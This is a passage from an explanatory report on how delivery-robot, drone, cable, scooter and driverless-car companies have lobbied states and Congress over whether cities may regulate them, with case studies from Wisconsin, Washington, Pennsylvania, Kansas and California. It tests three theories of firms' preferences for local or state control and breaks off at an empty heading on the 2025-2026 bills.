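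Wisconsin's 2017 act added delivery robots to its existing law on the Segway, a self-balancing scooter. That law let a municipality or county prohibit Segways "on all sidewalks under its jurisdiction or only on certain sidewalks," but not restrict them in other ways. Wisconsin's cities can therefore ban robots from sidewalks but not otherwise regulate them. This power to ban may have simply carried over from the Segway law, without Starship offering it or the bill's sponsors demanding it. Still, somebody chose that law as the model, and a company that wanted the same equipment rules everywhere had reason to be pleased with the choice.

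Wisconsin's legislators did not need much persuading either. Richmond reported that Catania told a Senate committee the Assembly speaker, Robin Vos, had seen a demonstration at a conference, and that Vos's staff had then asked Starship about bringing the robots to the state. The hearing took less than half an hour, and only the bill's two authors and Catania testified. The committee's chairman, Duey Stroebel, liked the idea but questioned whether the robots needed a law.

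The bill had no opponents, as this view predicts, but one would expect the same if nobody much cared about a company that had about 150 robots worldwide. The bill's clause on cities cannot have done much to win over the speaker, who was already keen.

### Local control or a year's delay in Washington

In Washington State in 2019, the cities had an organized lobby, and legislators were considering two competing bills on delivery robots. The House bill set up a full legal framework for the robots and let local governments prohibit them in part or all of their territory. The Senate's transportation committee passed a bill that would only have directed a work group to recommend legislation by December 1, according to the Association of Washington Cities (2019). Starship therefore stood to lose at least a year if the Senate bill passed instead.

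The House bill won, and in April the Senate unanimously passed an amended version, according to the Association of Washington Cities' *Delivery robot bill passes Senate* (2019). The association had worked with the sponsor on changes and supported the result because it "respects local control." Robots could operate in a city only within that city's rules. Starship played "a key role" in the bill, according to Robotics and Automation News' *Washington passes law allowing robots to take over the streets*, and its chief executive, Lex Bayer, publicly thanked the legislators and the governor.

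This is better evidence than Idaho's lopsided vote. The cities' association had a known interest, bargained over the text and then endorsed it, and the alternative was delay. But the House bill already included the power to prohibit robots before the final round of changes, so the association's support may have depended on something else it obtained. No company or legislator is on record as having traded local control for early permission.

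Washington's cities were slow to use this power. The Kirkland Municipal Code (2023) cites the state law as the source of the city's authority and gives operators only a limited authorization at first. It restricts where the robots may go, requires operators to submit reports and lets the city revoke permission. A robot company entering Kirkland therefore faces the kind of permit system that Wisconsin's law did not let Madison adopt.

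The Washington case also complicates the prediction that firms stop accepting local control as they grow. By the time Starship helped pass the state's law, seven other states had authorized its kind of robot and the company had made more than 50,000 deliveries. The law still gave cities more power than any of the three laws Starship had worked on in 2017. How much a firm concedes seems to depend at least as much on whom it is negotiating with as on its size.

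### Pennsylvania overrides its cities

By 2020, Amazon was testing a sidewalk robot called Scout, and FedEx was testing one called Roxo. Scout was about the size of Starship's robot, but Roxo stood nearly five feet tall and weighed more than 100 pounds, according to the Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center's *Sharing Spaces with Robots*. Pennsylvania's Senate Bill 1199, which Senator Ryan Aument introduced that year, allowed robots weighing up to 550 pounds without cargo. Axios called laws of this kind a boon to Amazon and FedEx. Starship's robots weighed about 35 pounds in 2017, so the company had little need for such a high limit.

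The bill gave the state transportation department, PennDOT, most of the authority over robots and left cities very little. The cities objected early. Amy Sturges, the Pennsylvania Municipal League's director of governmental affairs, argued in *Senate Bill 1199* (2020), a letter for a House hearing in July, that only a municipality could know whether its streets and sidewalks were ready for the robots. She asked what would happen when a robot met a wheelchair user on a sidewalk too narrow for both, who would tell the companies about a closed sidewalk, and how the robots would brake in winter. If PennDOT did not reject a company's annual plan within 30 days, the plan would take effect automatically, which left local governments "with no recourse at all."

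The Pennsylvania Municipal League opposed the state's delivery robot bill until the legislature removed the preemption. By September 2020, it was asking for an opt-out that would keep the robots out of a community until the community was ready. The 2017 laws Starship backed had given cities much the same power. The league's *Legislative Locator* (2020) reported that the bill was moving swiftly anyway. The version it described in September let municipalities regulate robots in any manner "not inconsistent with the act" or PennDOT's rules, but not ban them.

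The final law took away even that general power to regulate. Under section 8517 of Pennsylvania's vehicle code, a municipality may prohibit robots on a road or in a pedestrian area only after it consults the operator and determines that they "would constitute a hazard" there. It may also allow them on roads with speed limits above 25 and up to 35 miles per hour. Otherwise it "may not regulate the operation" of robots on its streets and sidewalks, though an operator must give it 30 days' notice before starting. *Powers of department* (2020), in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes, gives PennDOT "general and sole regulatory authority" over everything else.

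A borough that thinks a narrow sidewalk outside a school is unsafe for a 550-pound machine can consult the company, find a hazard and pass an ordinance for that sidewalk. But the clause doesn't let it act just because it wants fewer robots downtown or wants them off the streets during a festival. A borough that declared its entire territory a hazard might exceed its power under the law, and the operator would probably challenge it.

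The bill became law on November 1, 2020, without Governor Tom Wolf's signature, according to Yeadon Borough's *Personal Delivery Devices Now Permitted in Pedestrian Areas and Roadways*. Cities, disability advocates and the Teamsters union had opposed it. OTMA, a Pittsburgh transportation association, says the city's transportation department and others then spent months advising PennDOT on its rules in the hope of ensuring "least harm."

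Pennsylvania is the clearest evidence against the view that firms must accept local control to get permission. Its legislature knew that the cities objected and which clause would satisfy them, but passed the bill without it. By then, however, other states had allowed the robots for more than three years, so legislators could look at working services instead of relying on a promise. Local control may have been necessary to get permission when the robots were unfamiliar and become unnecessary later.

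The companies did accept other conditions in exchange for permission. According to the league's summary of the September bill, each operator needed a new authorization from PennDOT every year, at least $100,000 of liability insurance per incident and a plan for educating the public. For at least the first 90 days, a person also had to stay within 30 feet of each robot. Idaho's 2017 law had required none of this. Pennsylvania's legislators still wanted the robots supervised, and they assigned that job to the state.

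### The case for leaving cities in charge

The National Association of City Transportation Officials has argued that robots "should be severely restricted if not banned outright," because uncoordinated delivery services could flood the sidewalks. It objects to the robots as much as to preemption, and a robot company could reasonably fear cities that follow its advice.

Woo, Whittington and Arkin (2018), in *Urban Robotics*, made a friendlier argument for local power. A robot's success depends on its hardware and software, but also on the sidewalks, curbs and crossings around it, which cities design and pay for. Companies and cities therefore need to develop the robot and its surroundings together, by trial and error. Preemption interrupts that work and leaves residents to bear the risks of experiments they had no say in. Woo and colleagues would limit the federal government to guidance and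 expertise and have the states provide a supportive framework, with some protection against serious harm.

In Pittsburgh, a student who uses a wheelchair complained that a Starship robot had partly blocked a curb ramp. The university hosting the trial paused it, Starship adjusted the software, and the service opened afterward. The university's power to stop the trial thus led to an improvement in the robot.

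If Woo and colleagues are right, local control also benefits the firm. A company that is still developing its product can learn from a few interested cities, while a bad accident in a city that never wanted the robots could turn a legislature against it. A careful young firm might therefore want reluctant cities to be able to stay out. Starship's public statements don't go that far, and Tuohy's remark about not just showing up was about legal permission in general.

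### What happened to the clauses as the industry grew

The table compares the laws discussed here. It is uncertain which companies were behind the last three, because neither the statutes nor the local governments' associations name them.

| State and year | Company behind the bill | Power left to local governments |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, 2017 | Starship, reportedly with Amazon's support | Prohibit robots on designated sidewalks and crosswalks |
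| Idaho, 2017 | Starship | Adopt regulations for safe operation |
| Wisconsin, 2017 | Starship | Prohibit robots on some or all sidewalks, but not otherwise restrict them |
| Washington, 2019 | Starship | Set the local rules under which robots operate |
| Virginia, 2020 | Not named | Prohibit robots on designated sidewalks and crosswalks; add safety requirements on slow roads, but not prohibit robots there |
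| Pennsylvania, 2020 | Not named | Prohibit robots where they would be a hazard; open some faster roads to them |
| Idaho, 2022 | Not named | Adopt safety regulations consistent with the state law |

Two of the states that had welcomed Starship in 2017 later reduced the powers they had left to cities. As Virginia's 2020 bill moved through the legislature, the Virginia Association of Counties (VACo) won back some local power, and the robots' weight limit rose from 200 pounds in the original bill, as VACo described it, to 500 pounds in the law, as summarized in the Virginia General Assembly's *Electric personal delivery devices* (2020). The bill's proponents may have conceded power over sidewalks in exchange for the higher weight limit, though no account of the negotiation confirms this.

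The enacted law also allowed robots to travel along the side of roads with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less where they can't use a sidewalk or crosswalk. Virginia's code doesn't let localities ban this on their own roads, but it does let them add safety requirements. The state's ban on local rules about the robots' design, licensing and insurance most likely dates from the same act.

The Idaho Legislature (2022) made a shorter change, adding the words "consistent with this section" to the clause on local regulations while also allowing robots on the sides of highways. The current Idaho statute still authorizes robots on sidewalks and crosswalks, so a city would now find it hard to defend a complete ban. Dixon had heard in 2017 that a city could ban the robots if there were too many of them, but that assurance probably meant very little after the 2022 change.

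This sequence fits the view that firms accept local control early and want less of it later. Starship had about 1,000 robots by March 2021, nearly seven times as many as in April 2017, and Amazon and FedEx had the means to operate in hundreds of cities. But the timing doesn't show that growth caused the change, because the robots also became heavier and moved onto roads in the same years, and states have traditionally been more willing to regulate roads than sidewalks. New companies also entered the business, so the change may reflect what Amazon or FedEx wanted from the start, and Starship may not have changed its position. Showing that a firm stopped supporting local control after it grew would require evidence that the same firm sought both kinds of law, and the evidence for Starship ends with its support for strong local powers in Washington.

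The effect of the clauses on a bill's chances is just as hard to isolate. A fair comparison would need two bills that differed only in how they treated cities, but Idaho and Pennsylvania also differed in the size of the robots, the year, the strength of the cities' lobby and whether a major union opposed the bill.

Some states still leave control to local governments. The Pedestrian and Bicycle Information Center listed bills from 15 states in about 2021 and found that states generally left regulation and enforcement to municipalities. That was a fair description of Washington but not of Pennsylvania. Yeadon Borough, in an undated notice, said more than 20 states allow the robots. These laws now range from Washington's, which lets a city write its own permit rules, to Pennsylvania's, which requires a city to find a hazard first.

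Most recently, Louisiana's 2026 law and the first version of the Tennessee bill that DoorDash supported replaced the local power to ban with a power to regulate, the reverse of Wisconsin's arrangement.

The growth of the business could explain the difference. When Starship had 150 robots, a city's own equipment rules might have forced it to redesign the machine, while a ban in a city it did not serve cost it nothing. A company with restaurants, customers and robots already in a city loses a working business if the city bans it, so it risks more by letting cities have that power. It can also more easily afford to comply with limits on hours and routes.

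## The view that firms use lower-level rules against rivals

A rule that costs a firm money can still raise its profits if the rule costs its competitors more, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs. A firm that already complies with city or state rules therefore has a reason to defend them, because a competitor that does not yet comply would have to spend money catching up or stay out of the market. Such a firm supports whichever level of government burdens its competitors most, and it can be expected to change sides if those rules begin to burden it instead.

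### How a costly rule can pay

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compared the strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out a competitor and hopes to recover the money later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs need not lose money first. The rivals sell less or charge more as soon as their costs go up, so the firm gains immediately, even if they all stay in business. Salop and Scheffman described government regulation as one of several ways to raise rivals' costs, and wrote that a mandatory product standard "may exclude rivals while being virtually costless to the predator."

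Suppose two companies, A and B, deliver meals by robot in the same city. Each spends $5 per delivery, charges $6 and makes 500 deliveries a day. The city then requires a safety device. A's robot nearly meets the standard already, so the device adds only 20 cents to the cost of each delivery, compared with $1 for B. B raises its price to $6.80. Some of its customers switch to A and others stop ordering, and A can now charge $6.50. The table shows the result, and what might happen if the city banned B's robot instead. The figures are invented.

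| | No rule | Safety device required | B's robot banned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's cost per delivery | $5.00 | $5.20 | $5.00 |
| A's price | $6.00 | $6.50 | $7.00 |
| A's deliveries per day | 500 | 550 | 800 |
| A's daily profit | $500 | $715 | $1,600 |
| B's cost per delivery | $5.00 | $6.00 | – |
| B's price | $6.00 | $6.80 | – |
| B's deliveries per day | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| B's daily profit | $500 | $320 | $0 |

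A spends $110 a day on the device and still ends up $215 better off. Its customers pay more, and some people who used to order meals no longer do.

Not every rule of this kind pays. Salop and Scheffman modeled a dominant firm with many small rivals. The rivals' marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, determines how far a rule pushes up the market price, while the firm's own average cost determines what it gives up. The firm is sure to gain if the price would rise by more than its average cost does, which happens when

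ΔMC / ΔAC > 1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ)

Here ΔMC is the increase in the rivals' marginal cost, ΔAC is the increase in the firm's average cost, and σ is the firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which customers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 percent, and εₛ is the percentage by which rivals expand their output in response to the same rise. When ε is 1 and εₛ is 2, the right-hand side equals 2 for a firm with half the market, so the rule must add more than twice as much to the rivals' marginal cost as to the firm's average cost. For a firm with 90 percent of the market, the right-hand side equals 6. A firm with few competitors therefore gains little by burdening them. It also gains little if its customers can easily do without it, for instance by using a bicycle courier.

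A small company can use the strategy too. Salop and Scheffman's later paper, *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1987), showed that it doesn't necessarily require market power in the usual sense.

Local rules are well suited to hindering rivals because much of the cost of complying comes at the start. The first company in a city has already paid this cost, which may be high enough to keep newcomers out.

### The weight limits of 2017

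Delivery robots soon provided an apparent example. Recode's *A robot-delivery startup helped write state laws that are locking out competition* (April 2017) reported that Starship had helped write laws in Virginia and Idaho that allowed only light robots. The limit was 50 pounds in Virginia and 80 in Idaho, and Starship's robot weighed 40 pounds by Recode's figure. Marble, which had just begun delivering restaurant meals in San Francisco, used a robot weighing more than 80 pounds, so it could not have operated in either state. The Gita, a 70-pound robot that follows its owner around carrying bags, was light enough for Idaho but not for Virginia.

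Marble's chief executive, Matt Delaney, thought the limits were unreasonable. He said the company had based its robots on electric mobility scooters, which people already drive on sidewalks.

Legislators gave two different explanations for the weight limits. Villanueva, who had helped draft Virginia's law, said the 50-pound limit came out of a discussion about what pedestrians would find approachable and safe. Wisconsin was considering a bill with an 80-pound limit, and a spokesperson for one of its sponsors, Senator Chris Kapenga, said they chose the number by doubling the weight of Starship's robot. Idaho's limit is also exactly twice the robot's weight, though nobody told Recode how Idaho had chosen it.

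Starship denied trying to shut anyone out. Its chief operating officer, Allan Martinson, said the limits were "not random but based on safety estimates." He added that competitors were working in secret when Starship began its public affairs campaign, and that Starship still did not know their robots' specifications.

The Wisconsin explanation weakens Martinson's first point, since doubling the weight of one company's robot is not a way to estimate what is safe. But it makes his second point more believable. Legislators who had seen only one robot wrote a law around it and left some room. A company that wanted to exclude everyone else would probably not have asked for a limit twice as high as it needed. Virginia's limit looks more suspicious because it left only ten pounds to spare.

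Even so, Amazon and the food delivery company Grubhub had both supported Virginia's law, according to PYMNTS's *Virginia Leads The Nation In Legalizing Delivery Robots*. The sidewalk robot that Amazon introduced two years later weighed about 100 pounds, twice the law's limit. If Amazon didn't foresee that the limit would affect its own robot, Starship may not have foreseen which companies the limit would exclude either.

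Whatever their intent, the laws put heavier robots at a disadvantage. Recode reported that cities could change the weight limit, but that getting a city to do so could take a long time. Manhattan Institute's *Legislators, Don’t Thwart Robot Delivery*, a commentary from a free-market think tank, also argued that seeking exceptions city by city might be too expensive for some newcomers. As passed, however, the Virginia and Wisconsin laws probably didn't allow such exceptions, because they gave cities only the power to prohibit robots. The Wisconsin law that Governor Scott Walker signed in June kept the 80-pound limit (Fortune, 2017).

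The harm to competitors was mostly potential. Starship was not yet operating in any of the three states, and Virginia raised its weight limit from 50 to 500 pounds in 2020, according to LegiScan's *VA SB758* (2020).

The weight limits also do little to explain why Starship supported local control. They applied statewide and excluded heavier robots regardless of cities' wishes. Starship could have had them without cities having the power to ban robots, which put it at the same risk as other robot companies. Madison's proposed ordinance, which exempted the campus, came closer to using local power against rivals, but city officials wrote it for their own reasons.

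### Amazon and FedEx in Kansas

In Kansas, two large companies with very different robots lobbied on the same bill. Amazon lobbied first, in 2020. Its bill that year already had a 150-pound limit, according to *Opposition to SB 435* (Sartorius, 2020). In that testimony for the League of Kansas Municipalities, Sartorius complained that the bill neglected public safety. The league also objected that the bill gave communities no say over the robots, as it recalled in *Neutral Testimony for SB 161* (League of Kansas Municipalities, 2022). The pandemic cut the session short before the bill could advance.

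Amazon returned in February 2021 with Senate Bill 161, which kept the 150-pound limit but let a city or county prohibit robots in the interest of public safety. In return, the league dropped its opposition and became neutral.

FedEx supported the new bill but could not have used it. In *Support for SB 161, with requested amendments* (Oneto, 2021), FedEx lobbyist Evan Oneto asked for changes that would let the company take part. FedEx's delivery robot, Roxo, weighed 450 pounds and Amazon's Scout about 100, according to Sunflower State Journal's *Amazon wins early round for robot delivery vehicles*. Amazon's bill allowed 150 pounds and 6 miles per hour, while FedEx wanted 550 pounds, 10 miles per hour on sidewalks and permission to use the shoulders of roads. Oneto said that Roxo was heavier partly because of its "safety redundancies" (Sunflower State Journal, *Automated delivery legislation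 in doubt*). The cities replied that a machine of that size would endanger pedestrians.

In March 2021 the Senate commerce committee sided with the cities and kept both the 150-pound limit and the local power over robots. The Sunflower State Journal described this power as requiring Amazon to get local governments' approval, but the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on Senate Bill No. 161* (2021) lists only a power to prohibit, so the robots could have operated anywhere unless a local government banned them.

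The full Senate did not pass the bill until February 2022, by a vote of 24 to 15, still with the lower weight limit. Senators rejected an amendment that would have made Amazon present its planned routes to a city or county commission before starting, according to *Kan. Senate approves bill allowing robotic delivery after job-killing debate* (Taborda, 2022).

FedEx tried again in the House and got almost everything it wanted. The Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Supplemental Note on Senate Bill No. 161* (2022) records that the transportation committee raised the weight limit to 550 pounds and the speed limit to 10 miles per hour, and allowed the robots on road shoulders. The committee also required cities to hold a public hearing before restricting the robots. By then the cities' league said it understood FedEx's reasons and thanked both companies for their willingness to work with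 it. The final text of the Kansas Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 161* let local governments prohibit the robots for safety and regulate their operation but not their design.

The House passed this version 75 to 47, and the Senate accepted it 22 to 17. Governor Laura Kelly vetoed it on April 11, 2022. She said it did not make clear who would enforce the rules and that its liability provisions were ambiguous (The Lawrence Times, *Kelly pulls plug on electric delivery devices Amazon sought to operate on*, 2022). Two weeks later, no senator moved to reconsider the bill, so the veto stood (Kansas Legislature, *SB 161*).

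For about a year, Kansas had a bill that would have allowed Amazon's robot but not FedEx's. But the weight limit was in Amazon's bill before FedEx made its request, and it was the cities that defended it. Amazon kept supporting the bill in the House, where FedEx was asking for the higher limit. If Amazon had mainly wanted to keep FedEx out, it could have joined the cities in warning about 450-pound machines on sidewalks. Perhaps it needed FedEx's help to pass any bill.

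Amazon didn't use local power against FedEx either. Its first bill gave cities no power over delivery robots, and Amazon later agreed to let cities ban them because the cities demanded it. North Carolina's local governments won the power to ban them in much the same way, after a group representing them objected to language that would have barred local robot rules, according to WIRED's *Amazon and FedEx push to put delivery robots on your sidewalk* (2020).

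### Laws made to fit one company's robot

Carl Hansen, who heads government relations at Coco, another robot company, told Smart Cities Dive that differences between state laws often depend on which company led the effort to pass the bill. The laws Starship pushed for in 2017 and 2018 suited a robot that carries about 20 pounds of goods. In 2019 and 2020, Amazon and FedEx pushed for laws that suited their own robots.

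Companies could act as Hansen describes without hostility toward competitors. A company that pays lobbyists to pass a bill asks for what its own robot needs and has no reason to spend money on a competitor's. Stanford CIS's *Amazon and FedEx Push to Put Delivery Robots on Your Sidewalk* quotes Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, who said the companies' bills showed that well-placed companies had recognized that "now is the right time to shape favorable legislation on this topic," before it attracted wider attention.

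Companies still work this way. *DoorDash is laying the groundwork to bring autonomous deliveries to NM* (Montaño, 2026) reports that DoorDash gave New Mexico's legislators a model law in July 2026, when it presented Dot, its robot for bicycle lanes.

A weight limit can exclude later companies whether or not anyone intended it to. Coco's robots weigh 100 pounds and Serve Robotics' weigh 161, according to 商傳媒's *聖荷西送貨機器人無規範上路 道爾達什巨型機將登場引隱憂* (2026), a Taiwanese news report on robots in San Jose, California. The 2017 limits in Virginia and Idaho would have excluded both.

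Safety is still a serious reason for limiting weight. A moving robot's energy rises in proportion to its weight and to the square of its speed, so FedEx's terms in Kansas would have allowed about ten times as much energy in a collision as Amazon's. Smart Cities Dive contrasts Georgia, which allows 500-pound robots on sidewalks at up to 4 miles per hour, with New Hampshire, which allows only 80-pound robots but lets them travel at 10. An empty robot at the weight and speed limits has the same energy in both states. Legislators who cared only about collisions could therefore allow heavier robots that moved more slowly, whereas a weight limit set at twice the weight of Starship's robot would exclude anything heavier at any speed.

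### Cable operators and city franchises

Cable television is a much better example of established companies defending local power against competitors. Until 2005, a company that wanted to offer cable service generally needed a franchise from each city, which let it run lines along the streets in return for fees and other obligations. The cable operators already had theirs. Two telephone companies, Verizon and SBC (which became AT&T that year), were upgrading their networks to carry television and faced negotiations with thousands of local governments. They asked state legislatures for statewide franchises instead. The cable operators and many cities opposed the request.

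Keeping the local system placed almost no burden on the cable operators, because they had finished their own negotiations years earlier. The telephone companies had to spend money and, above all, time on the process, and every month of delay protected the cable operators' sales. In an order released in March 2007, the Federal Communications Commission found that the local process had become an unreasonable barrier to new competitors. The order gave cities 90 days to decide on applications from companies that already had access to the streets.

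The cable operators had a fair argument. Cities had often made them wire whole communities and carry public-access channels, and a telephone company with a statewide franchise might serve only the profitable neighborhoods. Texas passed the first of these laws in September 2005. It offered state franchises to newcomers at once but generally held existing operators to their city franchises until those expired. The cable industry, which had defended city franchises when its competitors needed them too, sued, and in 2012 a federal appeals court ruled that excluding the operators violated the First Amendment. The lawsuit suggests that the operators cared less about local authority than about whether their competitors were also subject to it.

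The theory predicts this change of sides. The operators also failed to preserve local control in most of the large states where they defended it, and by the end of 2007 more than a dozen other states had followed Texas.

### General Motors and driverless ride services

General Motors sought a similar advantage from state legislatures. It backed a Michigan bill, the SAVE Act, that would allow driverless ride services on public roads but only by vehicle manufacturers. This would have excluded Google and Uber, which were developing driverless technology but did not make cars. After technology companies objected, legislators added conditions under which non-manufacturers could qualify, and the governor signed the legislation in December 2016. General Motors supported similar bills in other states in early 2017, including Illinois and Tennessee. It defended the restriction as a safety measure.

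General Motors knew which competitors would be kept out by a clause naming the kind of company allowed to operate. It may have sincerely believed that car makers would run safer services, and it had a century of experience to support that belief. No one has shown that Starship knew whom the weight limit would keep out, and a weight limit can exclude competitors by accident.

General Motors wanted a restriction on who could compete and a single rule for those who could, and a state law could provide both. Michigan's law also barred cities from imposing their own rules on driverless ride services, so the company was not defending local control in the ordinary sense.

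### Scooter companies and city permits

Rental scooters came closer than ride-hailing to a system in which local permits protect the companies that hold them. Martin (2022), in *U.S. Micromobility Law (Major Road Work Ahead)*, found that state laws on scooter rental, unlike those on ride-hailing, have generally left local governments in full control. Wisconsin's 2019 law, for example, lets local governments regulate or prohibit short-term scooter rentals.

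Many cities used this power to cap the number of scooters or rental companies. Permit holders lose some business under a cap, but it also keeps out newcomers. Salop and Scheffman noted that a restriction can raise profits across an industry even when it burdens every firm equally, if others can't easily enter. On this view, a company with one of the few permits would favor local control, and a company without one would ask the state to override the city.

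But a company cannot be sure of getting a permit. Bird, Lime and Spin put scooters on San Francisco's streets in the spring of 2018 without waiting for permission. When the city awarded its first permits that August, it rejected all three and chose two smaller companies, Scoot and Skip. The market leaders could hardly have counted on that system to protect them.

Cities also had their own reasons for wanting control. Rental companies store scooters on public sidewalks, and Milwaukee argued in its 2018 lawsuit against Bird that any business occupying a sidewalk needed a city license. Scooter companies may have accepted local permits because they saw little chance of avoiding them.

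Martin's evidence on how states defined a scooter fits the theory better. State legislators had no model law to copy and disagreed about speeds, seats and wheels. Representatives of the major rental companies were satisfied as long as the definition covered their own scooters. When newer companies tried to compete by adding a seat or a third wheel, their vehicles often didn't meet the definition. As with the robots, the established companies could keep competitors out just by not asking for a broader law.

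San Jose may soon show whether delivery robot companies come to value city permits. In August 2026, dozens of robots from Coco and Serve were already working downtown under informal agreements with the city, mostly carrying orders for Uber Eats and DoorDash. 商傳媒 reported that the city planned to introduce permits that fall, with an annual fee of $200 to $250 per robot. The city would be able to limit the number of robots and companies if they seriously obstructed sidewalks or bicycle lanes. DoorDash was also planning to bring in its own 350-pound robot. If San Jose issues permits to the companies already there and then stops, Coco and Serve will have a new reason to defend the city's authority, because the limit will keep out competitors.

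## The view that firms lobby wherever they are strongest

A firm may have no fixed opinion about which level of government should regulate it. On this view, it works out whether the city council, the state legislature, a regulator or Congress is most likely to give it what it wants, then argues that this body should decide. If another body becomes friendlier, the firm changes its argument. Its support for local control needs no special explanation, because it would have supported the state or Congress if they had seemed more likely to give it what it wanted.

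American car makers did this in the 1960s, changing their position on state emissions rules as soon as other states began to follow California.

### Choosing a venue

The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave the idea its standard form in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They define a venue as any institution with the authority to decide a policy question, such as a court, an agency or a city council. Most questions have more than one venue, so people who lose in one can take the same demand to another. In their best-known example, as Yue and Wang summarize it in *Policy Learning in Nascent Industries’ Venue Shifting* (2023), activists who could not persuade national policymakers to stop new nuclear plants had more success pressing state and local governments to slow construction.

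Baumgartner and Jones also argued that an issue looks different in different venues. The federal officials who promoted nuclear reactors saw cheap energy and scientific progress, while people who lived nearby saw a hazard. A company that changes venue therefore also changes which arguments matter. In Congress, makers of driverless cars talk about road deaths and competition with China, but a city council is more likely to hear about blocked fire engines and drivers' jobs.

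The theory predicts that the same firm will defend a state's authority against its cities and attack that authority in Congress, if it expects better treatment from the higher level each time. The view that firms accept local control in exchange for early permission doesn't predict this, and neither does the view that they use local rules against rivals. But a firm that only wants a single rule might do the same, since both moves shift power to a higher level of government. The two explanations differ more clearly when the higher level is hostile. A firm that lobbies wherever it is strongest would then defend state or city power against a strict national law, and would accept a friendly city's offer without asking for anything broader.

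### Drone lobbying, 2013 to 2019

Yue and Wang tested part of the theory on small drones. The Federal Aviation Administration regulates the safety of drone flights but generally leaves privacy and zoning to state and local governments. Yue and Wang found 797 local drone bans in 27 states, most of which covered only certain places, such as parks, schools or public events. By 2019, 16 states had passed laws overruling local drone rules in whole or in part. Utah barred local governments from regulating private drone use, while Florida let cities keep rules on matters such as voyeurism and property damage.

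Yue and Wang counted the lobbyists that four drone trade associations employed to influence each state government each year, which gave them 350 observations. They compared these counts with the number of local bans in the previous year, controlling for lasting differences between states, nationwide changes over time, and factors such as protests and campaign contributions.

The associations employed more lobbyists where there were more local bans. The coefficient was 0.09, with a standard error of 0.01, and the outcome was the log of the number of lobbyists, multiplied by ten. Each additional ban was therefore associated with slightly under 1 percent more lobbyists, and 24 more bans, about one standard deviation, with roughly a quarter more. Yue and Wang report the effect of a single ban as 19.61 percent of the average number of lobbyists, which is hard to reconcile with how they scaled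 the variable.

The drone associations' response also depended on how the state was likely to react. They responded more strongly where the state as a whole voted more Republican than the places with bans, and where the state had already overruled local rules on e-cigarettes or the sharing economy. The industry's success in other states also seemed to strengthen the response, but that effect disappeared once Yue and Wang controlled for the other two factors. The associations put more effort into states where they could expect help, as the theory of venue choice predicts, whereas an industry that only wanted relief from local rules would have had reason to lobby in every state with bans.

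States with more lobbyists were also more likely to overrule their cities the following year. The coefficient was 0.04 on a scale from 0, for no overruling, to 2, for complete overruling. But if associations send lobbyists to legislatures they expect to agree with them, as the study's theory holds, some of those legislatures might have overruled their cities anyway. Lobbying probably had some effect, but it is hard to say how much.

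Local bans don't occur at random either. Yue and Wang tried to correct for this by reweighting their data by how windy each state was, because wind makes drones crash and crashes lead to bans. This does little to correct for influences unrelated to wind, such as local politics, that could affect both bans and lobbying. The estimates therefore depend mostly on the other controls. The associations also lobbied in only 14 states.

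The study covers only restrictive local rules, so it can't show whether the drone associations would have defended friendly cities against a hostile state government. This limit is more important for the question of local control. Yue and Wang had no records of lobbying in city halls, so they counted the associations' local educational events and conferences, and found fewer where there were more bans.

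### Who regulates a driverless car

Congress and the states divided the regulation of cars long before driverless ones existed. Under a 1966 law, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for the vehicle, including its brakes, lights and seat belts. A state may not enforce a different standard for any aspect of performance that a federal standard covers. States decide who may drive, write the traffic laws, register vehicles and require insurance.

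This division assumes that the car and its driver are separate. In a driverless car, the software is part of the vehicle and also does the driving, so a rule about how it behaves at a crosswalk could be either a vehicle standard or a traffic law. NHTSA has had no general standard for driving software, which has left the states considerable room to decide whether and how these cars may operate.

Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has begun developing federal requirements for how driverless cars behave on the road. The administration has also proposed dropping the requirement for brake pedals in highly automated cars, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. The pedal requirement is an ordinary vehicle standard, which only the federal government can change.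 This limits where firms can usefully lobby, because a company that wants to sell a car without pedals can't take its request to a friendlier state.

### State laws that overrule cities

Driverless-car companies have often gone to states to avoid city rules. In 2015 Tennessee forbade its local governments to ban cars for having self-driving technology. Texas went further in 2017 and barred cities from regulating the operation of automated vehicles. When cars from Cruise, General Motors' driverless-taxi company, blocked streets in Austin in 2023, the city could collect and publish complaints but could not limit the service.

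California gave two state agencies power over driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles licenses them, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry paying passengers. In 2024 the state let Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, expand from San Francisco into San Mateo County and parts of Los Angeles. State Senator Dave Cortese's bill that year, SB 915, would have let cities issue their own permits, according to KTVU Fox 2's *California 'Waymo' bill aims to give cities more authority*.

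The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association opposed SB 915, and the bill died in the Assembly. The industry was defending the state's authority against its cities, even though California's rules were among the strictest in the country. Two state agencies were still easier to deal with than dozens of city governments, some of which wanted the cars gone. The legislature passed a milder law, AB 1777, which lets police officers notify companies when their cars break traffic laws.

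Oregon had a similar argument in 2026 over House Bill 4085, which would have created a statewide framework for driverless cars and preempted local rules. Opponents said a city needed to be able to act quickly if a power outage stopped the cars in traffic, without waiting for a state agency in Salem. They accepted the need for statewide industry standards but also wanted local rules of the road.

### Congress in 2017 and 2018

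Companies were asking Congress to overrule states at the same time as they were asking states to overrule cities. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2017 would have barred states from setting their own rules on the design, construction or performance of driverless cars, but let them keep control of licensing, registration, insurance and traffic law. It would also have raised in stages the number of vehicles a manufacturer could exempt from federal standards each year, from 2,500 to 100,000. A coalition whose founders included Google, Uber, Lyft, Ford and Volvo supported legislation of this kind.

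The House passed the bill by voice vote in September 2017. A Senate committee approved a companion bill, the AV START Act, a month later, but several Democratic senators then blocked it, objecting that it would displace state safety rules before any federal standard replaced them. Trial lawyers wanted to stop companies from forcing injured people into private arbitration. The Senate bill's sponsors tried and failed to attach it to year-end legislation in December 2018, and both bills expired with that Congress.

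### The bills of 2025 and 2026

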